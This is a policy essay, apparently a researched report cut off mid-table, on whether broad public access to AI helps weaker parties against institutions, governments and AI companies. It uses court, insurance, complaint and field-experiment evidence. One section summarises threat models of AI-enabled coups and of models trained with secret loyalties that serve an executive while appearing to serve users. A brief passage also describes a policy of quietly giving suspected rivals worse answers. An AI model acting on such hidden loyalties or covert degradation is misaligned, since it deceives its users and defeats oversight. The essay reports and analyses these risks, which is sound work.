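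*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more among other litigants than among prisoners, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. Prisoners have little access to chatbots, so the gap fits the AI explanation. But prisoners are also less exposed to credit card debt and foreclosure, so economic hardship could also explain the gap.

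Zhang and colleagues also model the choice between hiring a lawyer, suing alone and giving up. Suppose a lawyer costs $6,000 and wins 80% of the time, while a person suing alone wins 40% of the time and puts effort worth $2,000 into the paperwork. AI cuts that effort to $500 without changing the chances of winning. With these invented numbers, the best choice depends on how much a successful claim would pay.

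| Value of the claim | Best choice before AI | Best choice with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,250 | Give up | Give up |
| $1,250 to $5,000 | Give up | Sue alone |
| $5,000 to $10,000 | Sue alone | Sue alone |
| $10,000 to $13,750 | Hire a lawyer | Sue alone |
| Over $13,750 | Hire a lawyer | Hire a lawyer |

People in the second row get a hearing they would not otherwise have had. Those in the fourth row halve their chance of winning but save enough on the lawyer to come out ahead on average. In both cases AI leaves people better off without making anyone more likely to win in court. Real federal filings suggest that gaining a hearing is more common than replacing a lawyer, because the number of cases brought by lawyers stayed roughly constant.

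Results in court have changed little. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% after it, according to Shah and Levy. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, losses fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Georgetown Law's response treats the fall in losses as a possible improvement that deserves more attention.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints that people without lawyers had filed since ChatGPT's release. The paper flagged complaints as probably AI-written if they had unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many words common in AI writing. Among freely drafted complaints, the flagged ones had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the rest. Yet courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the others. Too few cases reached a judgment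 to show any difference in win rates.

AI may have encouraged people with weak claims to sue, or filled their complaints with law that did not apply. Or people may have turned to AI because they had no other help, and would have done badly anyway. The comparison also covers only finished cases, so it overrepresents quick dismissals.

Individual successes are only anecdotal evidence, and there are anecdotes of failure too. NBC News reported in 2025 that Lynn White, a tenant in California, used ChatGPT and another AI service to overturn an eviction notice and avoid about $55,000 in penalties. In 2024 a Missouri appeals court ordered an employer who had represented himself in a wage dispute to pay $10,000 after his brief cited 22 cases that did not exist. His former employee had to answer the brief.

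Institutions also file more when writing takes less effort. In federal cases with lawyers on both sides, the number of docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in the first 180 days was 23% higher in mid-2025 than before AI. Georgetown Law's response cites evidence that companies use AI in state debt-collection cases, where a handful of firms bring most of the predatory lawsuits and hope defendants will not appear. Small savings per case add up for a company that files thousands of them.

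Courts have mostly responded with rules on how people may use AI. Many courts require lawyers to disclose AI use, and interim guidance bars federal judges from using it to draft opinions. Sherman's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* reports that some judges want courts to adapt their case management instead of restricting access.

### Insurance denials

Health insurance may be the area where people most often fail to pursue valid claims. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that insurers on the federal marketplace denied about 19% of claims for in-network care in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of those denials, and insurers upheld their decision in 56% of the appeals. People who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't. But even if a much smaller share of the unappealed denials were wrong, insurers would owe patients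 a great deal of money.

Several companies now use AI to draft appeals of insurance denials. One of them, Claimable, charges about $40 and has reported that roughly 80% of its appeals succeed. This self-reported figure covers only the denials the company agrees to take on, so it does not show how much the AI helped. Insurers do not publish how many appeals people wrote with AI, so even the growth in use is hard to measure.

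The best-known success is also an anecdote, about a hospital bill rather than an appeal. In 2025 Matt Rosenberg, a marketing consultant, said that Claude had helped reduce a dead relative's bill from $195,000 to $33,000 by finding charges that broke Medicare's billing rules. The patient's insurance had lapsed, and hospitals often accept much less than they first ask from uninsured patients, so we do not know what a firm letter written without AI would have achieved.

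Insurers automated claim reviews before most patients had a chatbot. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. California has since required a qualified clinician to make decisions about medical necessity. US law also generally sets deadlines for appeals and lets patients take many denials to an independent reviewer, an advantage that many tenants lack. This makes a better appeal letter more useful to patients, because someone outside the company may have to read it.

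### Planning objections

AI services can turn a neighbour's worries about a new building into arguments that cite planning policy. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that one British service, Objector, charged £45. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 surges in demand that officials or credible outsiders attribute to AI. The list includes consultations on British local plans, which now receive more responses, and more complex ones.

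None of this shows that objectors win more often. British planning officers are supposed to judge objections by their relevance, not their number. AI should therefore help a resident who has a valid ground for objecting but does not know how to express it, while repeating an argument that others have already made should add little. Objectors may also be well-off homeowners rather than the weaker party, and the people who would have lived in the new homes seldom write in.

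Authorities have begun using AI to analyse large numbers of comments. German and Japanese officials have also dismissed consultation responses in batches, and Japanese officials have blocked submissions from some internet addresses. These measures reduce the workload but could exclude a careful letter from someone who will live beside the project.

### Complaints and information requests

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, forwards people's complaints to financial companies for a response. It received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 3.2 million in 2024, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). About 88% concerned credit reports. The CFPB blames the increase on credit-repair companies and social media influencers as well as AI tools, so we cannot attribute all of it to individuals using chatbots.

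AI does seem to help people who file complaints with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) summarises a study by Shin and Kim of more than 820,000 CFPB complaints, in which those with signs of AI assistance were more likely to obtain relief. A company can often correct a record at little cost, and no judge tests the legal argument, which may explain why AI looks more useful here than in court. But only about 5% of the complaints showed these signs, so the study may have measured the benefit of writing better than everyone else, which would shrink once everyone's complaints improved.

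The three national credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with non-monetary relief, such as deleting an entry from a credit report. That was up about 60% from 1.3 million in 2024, while total complaints to the CFPB doubled. The people who got this relief may include many whose reports had been wrong for years. But the CFPB warns that companies used the non-monetary relief category inconsistently and that some businesses dispute accurate entries to raise customers' credit scores.

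In February 2026 the CFPB put new notices in front of its complaint form, telling people to take credit-report errors to the bureaus first. People must also attest that their complaint is truthful. The three bureaus and industry groups influenced the changes after complaining about credit-repair firms and AI bots, according to American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. Consumer advocates objected that people with complaints about mortgages or debt collection also see the notices (NCLC's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*). The bureaus had the advantage Galanter described, because they had reason to influence the rules for all complainants, while each complainant wanted one entry corrected.

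Public bodies elsewhere report similar surges. The journalist Martin Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaints services and found that complaints had generally risen over three years. In *Generative complaints*, he calls the evidence for AI's role circumstantial and leaves open whether complaints written with AI succeed more often. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants there had become more likely to win.

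Institutions' responses vary in how much they restrict access. Ireland's data protection regulator asked people to keep complaints short (Brennan, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, 2026). Ceredigion council in Wales rewrote its complaints policy to deal with AI (Wallace, *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*, 2026). Britain's information regulator tells public bodies that a request can be valid even if it cites invented case law, and that staff may correct the mistake (ICO, *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*). Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests.

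Schmitz and colleagues studied 84 surges and found that governments adopted AI tools in 21 and made access harder in 14. A government can impose a fee within weeks, but redesigning a service may take years. A fee that a reseller of records would barely notice may stop a poorer person from asking at all.

### When everyone files more

Suppose a tribunal can decide 1,000 claims a year and receives 1,000. If AI raises the number it receives to 1,500, the backlog grows by 500 a year, even if every extra claim is sound. After two years, a new claimant has to wait a year for a decision. Some people who would not have filed a claim without AI now win, but others wait longer for the same result.

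Galanter saw the same danger in overloaded courts. Delay reduces the value of a successful claim and raises the cost of pursuing it, so claimants settle for less. In the bargaining experiments, too, being able to wait was worth more than having the better model.

Delay helps the side that benefits from the status quo, which is not always the institution. A tenant facing eviction keeps the flat while the case is pending, and neighbours can sometimes stop a building project by delaying it. In most claims for money, however, the institution holds the money, so delay helps it.

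Self-represented cases filed in American federal courts since 2023 have so far ended about as quickly as those filed from 2015 to 2019. Yet by mid-2025 these cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The courts cannot easily add judges to handle the extra work, because only Congress can create permanent federal judgeships. Judges and their staff may have had time to spare, or they may be giving each filing less attention, and case durations don't show which.

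### When good writing stops being informative

AI can also make writing a less useful sign of the writer's effort and ability. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Before AI chatbots, employers were willing to pay more for workers whose applications closely addressed the job, because writing one took effort and more able workers tended to make that effort. After chatbots arrived, employers no longer paid extra for workers with tailored applications.

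Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the market to estimate what happens if applications reveal nothing about ability. Workers in the top fifth by ability get hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation, not observed hiring, but they show how a tool that improves everybody's application can make it harder for employers to identify the most able workers.

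A complaints officer faces a similar problem if a detailed, well-organised letter used to suggest a serious grievance. The nearest evidence from disputes is Cohen-Sasson's finding that courts more often dismissed complaints with more citations. A judge who takes citations as a sign of a carefully prepared case would now be misled, at least among complaints in an AI style.

Losing good writing as a signal can also help weaker parties. It often showed that the writer was educated or fluent in English, which has nothing to do with whether a bank overcharged them. An honest claimant with poor English gains if readers rely instead on documents such as receipts and inspection reports, but the repeat player gets another advantage if readers give more weight to a law firm's letterhead or to a company they already know.

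### Are more good claims being heard?

A rise in filings could also mean that the old number was too low. Filing used to be hard, which kept out people with good claims as well as bad ones. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the complaints flagged as AI-written came from people who had not appeared in it before, compared with 70% of the others, so serial complainers are not the main explanation. Early settlements in self-represented federal cases rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter. Some people also value a hearing even when they lose.

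The new self-represented plaintiffs are not mainly the poorest, though. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who obtained a fee waiver fell from 42% before AI to 36% after. Settlement counts also don't show how much anyone received, or whether an institution paid a small sum to get rid of a weak case.

Better data could show whether AI is helping people bring sound claims that would otherwise go unheard or just adding weak ones. Independent reviewers could judge a random sample of claims from before and after 2022, using the underlying documents so that polished writing did not sway them. If the share of sound claims held steady as the number of claims rose, that would mean many sound claims had previously gone unmade. Researchers would also need to know how much money successful claimants received, how long they waited, and whether people who filed without AI now did worse.

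An experiment could separate the benefit to one user from the effect on everyone else. Researchers could offer AI help to a tenth of eligible claimants at some randomly chosen offices and to nearly all of them at others. If people who got help did well at the offices where few were offered it, but total relief was no higher at the offices where nearly all were, the tool would mostly be moving its users ahead of other claimants. If total relief rose without longer waits, more people would be getting what the institution owed them.

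## Can wide access restrain a government or an AI company?

A landlord may outspend a tenant who sues, but the landlord doesn't run the court or own the tenant's AI model. A government commands the police and appoints many of the officials who might punish its abuses. An AI company can change the model its critics use against it. Wide access therefore has to achieve more to restrain a government or an AI company than it does to help a tenant against a landlord.

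### Why many capable actors might prevent a takeover

The best argument for wide access here is that it could stop anyone from getting too far ahead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2025 that having many capable actors makes it harder for any one to become dominant suddenly or in secret.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the danger of unequal access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuasion. The researchers estimate that by 2030 a single company could run millions or even billions of copies of such AI. If only a few executives or officials could use those copies, they could search a constitution for weaknesses, break into military computers, or develop weapons without engineers who might report them. If everyone had the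 same capabilities, the researchers think a takeover would still be hard, because "different actors could keep each other in check".

An opposition party could ask its own AI how a president might exploit an emergency decree. A power company could find the flaws in its systems before a plotter did. Each would need AI about as good as the plotter's, at about the same time. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, as Forethought researchers point out. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a head start of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability.

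Advocates of wide access also see central control as a danger in itself. In a 2024 essay for Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, the author complains that arguments for closed AI overlook the risk of "centralized control of powerful technologies". Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop this point in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from April 2025. They recall that Leninists promised a temporary dictatorship on the workers' behalf, after which the state would wither away, but the concentrated power passed to Stalin instead. Drago and Laine expect similar trouble from plans to put all advanced AI into one government project, however good its founders' intentions.

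They also criticise an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a world in which technology lets ordinary people cause mass destruction. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would monitor the recordings, and officers would respond to anything suspicious. This might prevent some catastrophes, but the people running the system would know if anyone organised against them.

These are good arguments against exclusive access. They are less convincing as arguments that public access is enough, because a government or company has several ways to keep an advantage over people who use the same model.

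### Access that someone else can withdraw

Most people use AI by sending requests to a company's computers. The company can close their accounts, and a government can order it to. In January 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government shut down nearly all of the country's internet for about five days. A similar shutdown today would cut protesters off from every AI model hosted abroad, while the government could keep its own models running on a private network.

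A government could also withdraw access selectively. Taking AI away from everybody would be costly and unpopular, but the government could close the accounts of a few hundred organisers while millions of other people kept theirs. A company could do the same to its critics, or quietly give them worse answers. Anthropic's abandoned policy would have allowed it to quietly give worse answers to suspected rivals. Konwinski objected less to the policy itself than to the company's belief that "the decision was theirs to make".

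Drago and Laine want people to have "owned rather than borrowed power". Open-weight models partly meet that aim, because a developer cannot recall a downloaded copy. Drago and Laine also want cheaper home computing, models that small businesses can adapt to their work, and ways to train new models across computers with many different owners.

Konwinski makes a similar case from the history of the internet, which grew on open protocols that anybody could build on without a telephone company's permission. But Egypt's internet used the same open protocols. The government could shut it down because nearly all the traffic passed through a few providers, and it could give those providers orders.

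Powerful open-weight models have a similar weakness, since the largest need more hardware than most people own. Drago and Laine explain that hosted AI is cheap because providers pool many users' requests to keep expensive chips busy. Someone who buys their own hardware pays for it even while it sits idle. Most users of large open-weight models will therefore rent from a data centre, which a government can order to drop a customer. Drago and Laine suggest "confidential computing", which prevents the data centre's operator from reading a customer's work but not from switching off the machine.

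A downloaded model protects its users well against suddenly losing access to AI. An opposition group could keep translating documents, checking the law and planning meetings after losing its accounts. A downloaded model protects them less well against a company or government that keeps upgrading to better models.

An AI company has a further advantage over its customers, because it trains the model they would use to resist it. The Forethought researchers worry that a model could have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its user while actually serving someone else, such as the company's chief executive. If AI systems made up most of the research staff, the chief executive could have them build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then build it into the generation after that. The researchers thought this would be very difficult to do unnoticed with the technology of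 early 2025, but expected it to become easier as AI took over AI development.

Wide access could make a secret loyalty in a company's model more dangerous, because the company's regulators and critics might all rely on that model. Publishing the weights would let outsiders test the model, but the researchers think a thorough audit also needs the training data and ideally the code. Independent suppliers would help more, since another company's model might not have the same loyalty.

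### Rulers who no longer need people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse to cooperate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that this dependence may have done more than elections to keep governments acting in people's interests. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that states educated their people and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxes and motivated soldiers.

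AI could remove this dependence gradually. As it took over people's work, a government could raise more of its revenue from AI companies' profits and less from wages. Drones and robots could replace soldiers, and software could replace the officials who decide how to apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing the rest of the population, so they have less reason to listen to it.

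A general strike would put less pressure on a government if AI did most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American national income has gone to workers for more than a century. If we take that share as a rough measure of how much output depends on workers, a strike by a fifth of them would cut output by about 12%. If AI reduced the share to 6%, the same strike would cut output by only 1.2%, which a government could probably wait out. Giving every striker an excellent AI agent would not restore the pressure, because employers could run the same agent without the striker. A few workers in essential jobs, such as power station engineers, might keep more influence than their wages suggest.

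The Forethought researchers describe a faster route, a coup using military robots. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. But a head of state is often formally in charge of the military, and could demand that its robots obey presidential orders. Only part of the army would have to be automated, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. The new ruler could then use AI workers to replace people who went on strike.

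*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption, which underlies gradual scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues, that AI progress will be uninterrupted. If progress stalled, rulers would need people for longer. This is a fair criticism of forecasts in which the whole economy changes, but it is less reassuring about a coup, which might need only a few thousand military robots.

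Oil wealth can make a government need its people less, but the government does not automatically stop serving them. Norway discovered large oil fields in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong courts, parties and unions. But it still depended on its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, so its history cannot show what happens when a government needs hardly any of them.

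Drago and Laine respond by proposing a more ambitious kind of access. They want AI tools that make people more productive, so that governments and companies have a reason to keep investing in people. Later, each person would have an AI agent that earned them money, which the state would tax. Unlike a chatbot subscription, this would give people something the government needed.

If everyone had identical agents, competition would push the price of the agents' work down towards the cost of running them, and most of the profit would go to whoever owned the chips, land or data. Drago and Laine partly anticipate this, since they want each agent to use its owner's knowledge and judgement, and want people to control their own data. They also admit that making people more productive is not a permanent solution. In 2025 they hoped for at least a few more years in which AI would struggle with long,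 vaguely defined work. Anthropic's best models now complete most of the very long tasks in Amazon's tests, so there may be less time than they hoped.

Another response is to build military AI that can refuse orders. The Forethought researchers propose that military AI should follow the law, come from several suppliers and reject orders to help with a coup. They acknowledge that it is hard to say what an AI should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. If it worked, this would restore some of the protection lost when robots replace soldiers, who can refuse orders. But it concerns how governments buy and design their own systems, and public access to excellent AI wouldn't necessarily give people any influence over that.

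### Surveillance and protest in China

Facial recognition offers earlier evidence of what AI can do for a government that also controls the cameras and the police. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of unrest across China since the early 2010s with local governments' contracts for facial-recognition software. Police bought more of the software in the three months after unrest in their area.

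Police buy more of the software where they expect trouble, so comparing unrest in places with more and less of it would be misleading. The researchers instead measured the effect of weather that makes local protest more likely on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country, because neither protesters nor police choose the weather. Such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest in areas whose police had bought one standard deviation more AI (a common measure of how much areas differ). A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half.

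Buying cameras without the software had no such effect, which fits the earlier point that a video archive becomes much more powerful once a machine can search it. AI bought by agencies other than the police also made little difference. This suggests that the effect depended on policing, and not just on well-run local governments buying more technology.

The estimates are uncertain. With some statistical controls, the main estimate falls just short of statistical significance, and a rough calculation suggests that the difference between police and non-police AI could be due to chance. The unrest data come from news reports, which Chinese censors can suppress, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which may be censored to different degrees. Beraja and colleagues also caution that they do not claim China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

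A year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. That leaves fewer officers on the street who might sympathise with a crowd, which is a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The purchases also helped the software companies pay for better tools of control. Two years after their first police contract following local unrest, the companies had produced about 49% more software products, including commercial ones, and were three times as likely to begin exporting.

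If Chinese protesters had the same facial-recognition software as the police, they might be able to identify a plain-clothes officer in a photograph. But the government would still have the street cameras, the identity records and officers who could visit a protester at home. The protesters would also have no independent court to take the officer's name to.

Drago and Laine propose using AI to watch governments in return, for instance by working out which companies lobbied for a bill and which changes they wanted. That could be very useful in a country with public records, a free press and competitive elections. If a government publishes little and arrests its critics, the tool would have less to search and its users would be in more danger. People under either kind of government could withhold some information from it by keeping personal data on their own devices, but street cameras could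 still record their faces.

### Wide access also arms dangerous people

Alexander answered Altman's argument about "Dr. Evil" with a story inspired by H. G. Wells, whose 1914 novel imagined atomic bombs. In the story, thinkers in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise such weapons. They discover a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, without rare uranium, but a small mistake would destroy half the planet. To prevent a monopoly, they send the instructions to every household. The world soon blows up, because a single error is enough to cause disaster however many good people there are.

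Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, raised a related concern in an email that Willison quotes. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything could help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". On this view, openness may help powerful actors the most, because only they have the hardware to exploit what others publish. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should share the benefits of AI but not necessarily all of the science.

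Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in 2017 after an earlier draft, says in its abstract that openness about safety measures and goals is probably good. But the abstract, part of which appears in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), also says that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could make the race between developers so close that the winner could not take precautions and still win. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applied that worry to OpenAI, arguing that the company's published results would help create competitors who cared less about safety. Bostrom still expected openness to be good on balance in the short and medium term.

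Those early arguments were mainly about who might build dangerous AI. By January 2026, when Amodei set out the main risks of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, ordinary users had become a larger part of the concern. Amodei warns that AI could break the connection between ability and motive. Someone with the skill to make a biological weapon has usually spent years in training and has a career to lose, while most people who would want to use one lack the skill. An AI that supplies the skill to those people removes that protection.

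Even if almost everyone is well-intentioned, that may not be enough to prevent a successful attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight billion people have such an AI, one in ten million tries to use it for an attack, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. There would be 800 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be more than 99.9%. If only 10,000 people had access and they were no more dangerous than average, there would probably be no attempts. Restricting access can therefore greatly reduce this risk, even though nearly everyone it shuts out is harmless.

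Amodei also lists using AI to seize power among the main dangers, and includes democracies among the governments that might misuse it. He doubts that our social and political systems have "the maturity to wield" the power AI will give them (quoted in Kahn, 2026). That doubt applies to the few people who would control a restricted technology as well as to the public. Quartz noted that Amodei delivered this warning from "a podium built out of venture capital". Rules against open-weight models would also remove some of Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

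*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Alexander, treated secret projects as less of a threat. It predicted that early human-level AI would need computing power that only a few institutions had, so governments could detect a Dr. Evil and stop him. Training a leading model still requires huge resources, but running a published one requires far less. Like Zuckerberg's argument, the reply also depends on governments keeping the upper hand, so it cannot explain what would restrain them.

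Drago and Laine agree that spreading AI would arm dangerous people, and would respond by making the world harder to attack. They want companies that make DNA to screen their orders, and cities to test sewage for spreading germs. Ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems could kill germs in the air. They add that people who value wide access should care most about these defences, because a catastrophe caused by AI would probably lead frightened governments to centralise it. However, equipping ventilation systems across a country would take years, and nobody can recall an open-weight model in the meantime.

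### Attackers and defenders in software

The Chatham House essay described most fears about AI as "uncertain, extrapolated and exaggerated" in 2024. That description is harder to apply to computer security in 2026, because attackers and defenders now both use AI to find software flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

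The total of 100,000 is partly good news for defenders, since they can repair only the flaws they know about. But publishing a flaw also tells attackers where to look, and they may exploit it before defenders repair it. The steady 1.4% suggests that AI has not made the average flaw more likely to be exploited. Still, 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 at the same rate in 2025, so the danger to users has grown. The 1,400 also leaves out any flaws that attackers have found and kept secret.

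Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed, or about 4%, and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some of the others may be recent, or may have been fixed without the list being updated. Even so, the backlog suggests that having the same AI as attackers is not enough to keep defenders safe. Someone still has to confirm each flaw, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and persuade users to install it.

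Money and staff make a difference in fixing flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may receive equally good reports but have only a few evenings to deal with them. Drago and Laine expected the greatest danger to be in old software at organisations with little technical skill, especially where it controls physical infrastructure. They propose using AI to rewrite such software from scratch.

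The Forethought researchers would give powerful hacking AI to the people who secure critical systems before releasing it more widely. Several parties would watch how they used it, because someone who finds a flaw can repair it or secretly keep it for an attack. This deliberately unequal access gives defenders time to make repairs, but it requires trusting whoever chooses the defenders.

Software repairs can still protect a weak party from a very strong one. A journalist and a police chief who own the same model of phone get the same security updates. If the police were using a flaw to read the journalist's messages, an update that closes it ends that access without the journalist having to win in court. This is one of the best cases for wide access as a check on governments, but it depends on the phone's maker finding the flaw and remaining free to repair it. A government may buy knowledge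 of flaws before the maker discovers them, or press the maker to leave one open.

### Preventing a seizure of power, or living under one

People living under a dictatorship could gain a great deal from AI, including medical advice, education and help with official forms. A dictator might be happy to provide all of this, because contented people cause less trouble. For access to AI to prevent a seizure of power, people who can stop the plotters must have it while they can still act and before the plotters can cut them off.

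For this reason, the Forethought researchers recommend different access for different capabilities.

| What the AI can do | Who should have access | What this could help prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Give strategic advice | The public where possible; otherwise company staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | One faction outplanning everybody else |
| Find and exploit software flaws | People securing critical systems first, others later | Plotters taking control of military or government computers |
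| Carry out AI research | AI company employees and auditors | Executives hiding loyalties in new models |
| Develop weapons | No wide access; several government bodies oversee the work | A small group secretly building its own armed force |

Only the first row gives the public access from the start. The other rows depend on people with particular jobs and powers, such as an auditor who can inspect a company's training data or an official who can halt a weapons programme. These people need AI comparable to what they oversee, and a law that gave every citizen the same chatbot on the same terms would not provide it.

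Public access to AI can help prevent a seizure of power while the government still depends on soldiers, officials and workers. Citizens could use AI to notice that an emergency law removes the courts' powers, explain it to others and organise a strike before the law takes effect. Soldiers and officials could use it to check whether an order is legal. If machines had replaced most of these people, the same AI could still help citizens understand the new rules and avoid punishment, but they would have little left to withhold from the government.

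## What has to accompany access for it to work?

Citizens who learn how badly a public service performs might press the people who run it to do better. Researchers tested this idea in field experiments long before AI chatbots. Some gave people only information, while others also sent in auditors. AI makes information much easier to get and use, so the results help show what a weaker party needs besides information.

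### Report cards in Ugandan clinics

In 2004 Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson began a trial at 50 rural clinics in Uganda, where about half the staff were absent on a typical day. At a randomly chosen half of the clinics, residents and staff saw report cards on the clinic's performance and agreed on improvements. After a year, deaths of children under five were 26% lower near those clinics than near the others. *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017) reports that more than four years after the trial began, deaths were still 23% lower.

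They also tried a cheaper version at 13 of another 25 clinics, with the same kind of meetings but no report cards. It had little effect. People without performance data mostly asked higher authorities for more money and supplies, while those with the data concentrated on things they or the staff could change, such as absences and waiting times. A trial of 25 clinics could easily have missed a moderate fall in deaths, but the difference in what people asked for is a good reason to think the information mattered.

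A decade later, a much larger trial copied the original design as closely as possible. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, followed 187 Ugandan health centres and 7,288 households. After 20 months, the quality of care had improved by 0.07 standard deviations, a very small amount. Child mortality had not measurably changed, and citizens were not monitoring or pressuring staff any more than before.

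Raffler and colleagues note that citizens had no way to punish poor work, and that staff could plausibly blame bad service on a shortage of money or drugs. Local government officials did have authority over staff, and the effect on quality nearly doubled where they attended the meetings. But the officials chose which meetings to attend, and may have chosen places where staff were already more willing to improve.

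The lack of an enforcer cannot fully explain the weaker results, because the residents' committees in the first trial had no power to discipline staff either. Raffler and colleagues suggest that big gains were easier in 2004, when health was worse. In their own trial, child deaths did fall in the areas where they had been most common. Information alone can sometimes help a lot, though perhaps mainly where staff can make large improvements with little effort.

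### Auditors in Indonesia and Brazil

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) directly compared auditors with ordinary villagers in an experiment across 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what each had really cost. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

Some randomly chosen villages learned before construction that the chance of a government audit of their project had risen from the usual 4% to 100%. Missing spending fell by about eight percentage points. In other villages, researchers sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending did not fall measurably on average.

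Criminal prosecutions were rare, so the auditors' power came largely from reading their findings aloud at a public village meeting. Officials could expect trouble with their neighbours and might lose future projects. The audits relied on the villagers too, but the villagers now had findings from auditors who had inspected the books and the road.

Almost 20% of spending was still missing in the audited villages, and officials there gave more of the project's jobs to relatives. Most of the auditors' findings concerned procedures. With today's AI, officials could produce much better paperwork and villagers could check it more thoroughly, but somebody would still have to dig up the road to measure the gravel.

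In Brazil, courts played a larger part. Since 2003, a federal agency there has used a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a description of a study by the research centre J-PAL, reports that municipalities with a past audit had 7.9% fewer acts of corruption than those undergoing their first. The researchers estimate that fear of legal consequences accounted for about 72% of the fall. That share comes from a model, not from the lottery, but the legal effect was concentrated in places with a local judicial district, as one would expect if courts mattered.

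Corruption also fell in municipalities next to audited ones if they had local radio or television, but J-PAL reports no similar effect in those without. News coverage of the audits seems to have made officials who had not been audited worry that they might be next.

### Telling voters about politicians

Voters can remove a politician, and a project called Metaketa tested whether they need only better information to hold politicians to account. Seven research teams planned coordinated trials, and six completed them, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. In the two months before an election, the teams used leaflets, texts or videos to tell randomly chosen voters how their politicians had performed.

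*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) combined 24,007 observations from these trials. Support for the incumbent rose by 0.6 percentage points when the news was better than voters had expected (95% interval −2.0 to 3.2) and by 0.4 points when it was worse (95% interval −2.8 to 3.5). Neither result is distinguishable from no effect.

Voters had the power to act on the information, but it did not change what they thought of politicians' honesty or effort, so they acted no differently. In three of the trials, some voters received the information in public, knowing that others had heard it too. Good news then had a large effect, but one trial accounted for most of it. A chatbot that answers each voter privately would lack this possible advantage.

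### What each AI proposal would repair

Most of the measures proposed to accompany access would help with the first three of the four steps between getting a tool and seeing an enforcer impose a consequence.

| Proposal | Step it would help with | Who would probably pay | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
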